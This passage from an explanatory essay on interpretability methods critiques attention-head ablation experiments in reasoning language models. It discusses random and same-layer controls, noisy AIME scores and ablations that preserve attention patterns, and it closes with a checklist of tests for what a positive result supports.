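In a more demanding control, the researchers injected random numbers into each head and selected the heads where this worked best. This procedure can't select heads for the information they carry, but Dura and colleagues note that it may favour heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Zeroing these heads left only 4 right answers. The difference between 4 and 0 is not statistically significant (p = 0.125 by the same test), so the experiment can't rule out that zeroing the chosen heads has a large effect mainly because the model is easily disrupted there.

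The random heads are also a weak control because they match the chosen heads in number but not in layer. Only about 5 percent of the chosen heads were in the first eight layers, compared with a third of all heads. The published procedure draws new random heads for every token, which may do less harm than removing the same set throughout. The researchers chose heads for each problem using the model's run on that problem, so they didn't test the chosen heads on new problems.

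Zeroing the chosen heads led to different kinds of errors. When asked how many 4-square-foot tiles cover a room of 2 by 12 feet, the model correctly calculated an area of 24, then repeated the multiplication without giving an answer. In a problem about planks and nails, it inserted the number 24 and the six friends from the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions, including separating the example from the question and producing numbers, and not as a pure reasoning circuit.

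The results on bare equations support this reading. These prompts contained no story and no written reasoning, yet zeroing the chosen heads reduced the number of right answers from 11 to 3. Zeroing random heads changed nothing. The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones for arithmetic, but they aren't specific to multi-step reasoning.

### Heads from another task

A different control is to zero heads that matter for an unrelated task. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with the same models before distillation. They zeroed between 5 and 10 of the heads that were active only in the reasoning model. For comparison, they zeroed heads active only in the original model, and heads active on trivia questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two editions of the AIME competition, a set of hard science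 questions (GPQA), and the AMC competition.

| Model and heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, starting-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
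| 7B, starting-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues treat a change in performance after zeroing as strong causal evidence that the reasoning heads are a critical part of the new ability. Zeroing those heads did make the smaller model worse on all four tests, but zeroing the trivia heads caused by far the largest drop, with every score falling to zero. The trivia heads probably do something the model needs for any kind of text. If the researchers had tested only those heads, and only on mathematics, they might have called them the core of the model's reasoning.

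In the larger model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score by at least 10 points. The test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so gains of this size may be partly noise.

Varying the strength of the intervention can help detect such noise. In Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, zeroing the heads active only in that mode raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, but halving their output lowered it to 20.0. If the heads only hurt performance, we would expect halving their output to give a score between 30.0 and 36.6. This suggests that the score is too noisy to rely on or that the heads interact in a more complicated way.

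### Receiver heads against others in their layers

The receiver-head experiment in *Thought Anchors* has a better control, because Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver heads with other heads from the same layers. Their description says that they "ablated" the heads, without specifying whether they used zero or another replacement. Accuracy on the 32 problems was as follows:

| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Other heads, same layers |
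|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | |
| 128 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Removing 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, caused a drop of 36.4 points. Removing the same number of control heads caused a drop of 26.8 points, so about three quarters of the first drop would probably have followed from removing any similar group. The remaining 9.6 points are the evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads. The two intervals overlap, but both groups were tested on the same problems, and comparing them gave p = 0.02.

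This is moderate evidence. The difference was significant only at the largest of the three sizes, and a strict correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.06. Removing over a quarter of the heads is also a severe intervention. At 128 heads, which include all the heads that Bogdan and colleagues used to score sentences, neither group made a significant difference.

One small follow-up measured how removing receiver heads changed the counterfactual importance of sentences in a single problem. Planning sentences became about twice as important, and computation sentences became less important. But planning sentences also became more important when random heads were removed, so the increase may have little to do with receiver heads. The follow-up used only 12 continuations, and if the filter for meaning kept half of them, each estimate would rest on about six, fewer than the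 ten or so that Bogdan and colleagues consider necessary. The result can't support a general conclusion about receiver heads, though it could motivate a larger experiment.

### From heads back to steps

Even a clear effect of removing receiver heads wouldn't show that the steps they attend to are important, because removing a head removes its contribution from everything it reads. Suppose a head at the answer adds 1.0 to the score of the 8, with 0.9 coming from the question and 0.1 from s3. Zeroing the head lowers the score by 1.0, but blocking its attention to s3 with its other weights held fixed lowers it by only 0.1.

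This is a real possibility for receiver heads, since kurtosis can select heads that give the trace very little attention.

The link is weaker still when the model continues freely. With the heads zeroed from the start, the model writes a different trace, which may never include the steps that scored high in the original. The accuracy then reflects how well the altered model reasons in general.

To connect heads with steps, a researcher can keep the original trace and block particular heads from attending to particular steps. The invented results below show how much the log-probability of the right answer falls in each of the four resulting conditions. The matched steps have the same length, position and total attention as the high-scoring ones.

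| Heads blocked | From high-scoring steps | From matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Other heads, same layers | 0.50 | 0.15 |

High-scoring steps matter more than matched steps whether the researcher blocks receiver heads (by 0.40) or other heads (by 0.35). This result would support the ranking of the steps, but it would suggest that receiver heads have almost no special role in reading them. If the second row were 0.15 and 0.15 instead, the model would seem to rely on receiver heads in particular to use those steps.

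### When the intervention changes the route

The size of an effect can also depend on how the model reacts to the intervention. For example, in their addition study, Kang and colleagues at Brown University changed values instead of zeroing them, and the model mostly followed a changed digit only when they altered its middle layers. A researcher who tested a single layer might therefore conclude that the written step determines the result if they chose layer 10, or that it hardly matters if they chose layer 2.

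One experiment tested whether the model attends elsewhere once it has detected an error. It changed a digit in the text of the second partial sum in 256 additions and held the model's attention weights fixed. Some of the weights came from ordinary runs on 20 other additions, and some came from runs on those 20 additions with a digit changed.

| Attention weights | Result followed the changed digit |
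|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with a changed digit | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

When its attention weights were fixed to those from ordinary runs, the model followed the changed digit more than three times as often as when it could adjust them. Fixing the weights alone can't explain this, because weights from altered runs had no such effect. The model apparently uses the written step in ordinary runs, but uses it less when the step contains an error.

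The pattern was clearest for this step and weaker for most others. Still, the experiment shows that the same step can have a small or large effect, depending on the layer and whether attention can adjust. Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant part of the model's state activated a dormant pathway. A large effect can therefore come from a pathway that the intact model doesn't use.

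A researcher who zeroes heads can make a similar comparison by running both a full and a pattern-preserving ablation. If accuracy falls only in the full ablation, zeroing does harm by changing where other heads attend. The removed heads may have helped guide that attention, or the zeros may simply have disrupted later heads.

### What a positive result supports

A researcher can test the main alternative explanations one at a time:

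- Use the average output instead of zero. If most of the drop remains, the model was using information that varies between problems.
- Compare the chosen heads with many sets of other heads from the same layers, and with heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The relevant effect is the excess over these controls, not the whole drop.
- Test a task that needs the same kind of output but little reasoning, such as copying a number. If performance falls just as much there, the heads probably serve a more general purpose.
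- If the model doesn't stop, close the trace and ask for the answer, so that a failure to stop doesn't count as a failure to reason.
- Choose the heads on some problems and measure the effect on others.

If the drop survives all of these tests, the researcher can conclude that the model uses information from these heads to solve problems of this kind, and that it depends on them more than on comparable heads. Other heads may still carry the same information. The result also doesn't identify which steps the information came from.

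To support a claim about a specific step, an experiment has to mask that step. Suppose blocking all later attention to s3 makes the 8 much less likely, while blocking matched steps does not, and the effect appears both with attention free and with it fixed. This is good evidence that the model uses s3 directly when it produces the rest of this trace. The copy of the 8 in s4 makes such an effect harder to find, so s3 probably contributes something that s4 doesn't replace. The result doesn't show whether the model would have reached 8 without ever writing s3, which requires resampling to test.
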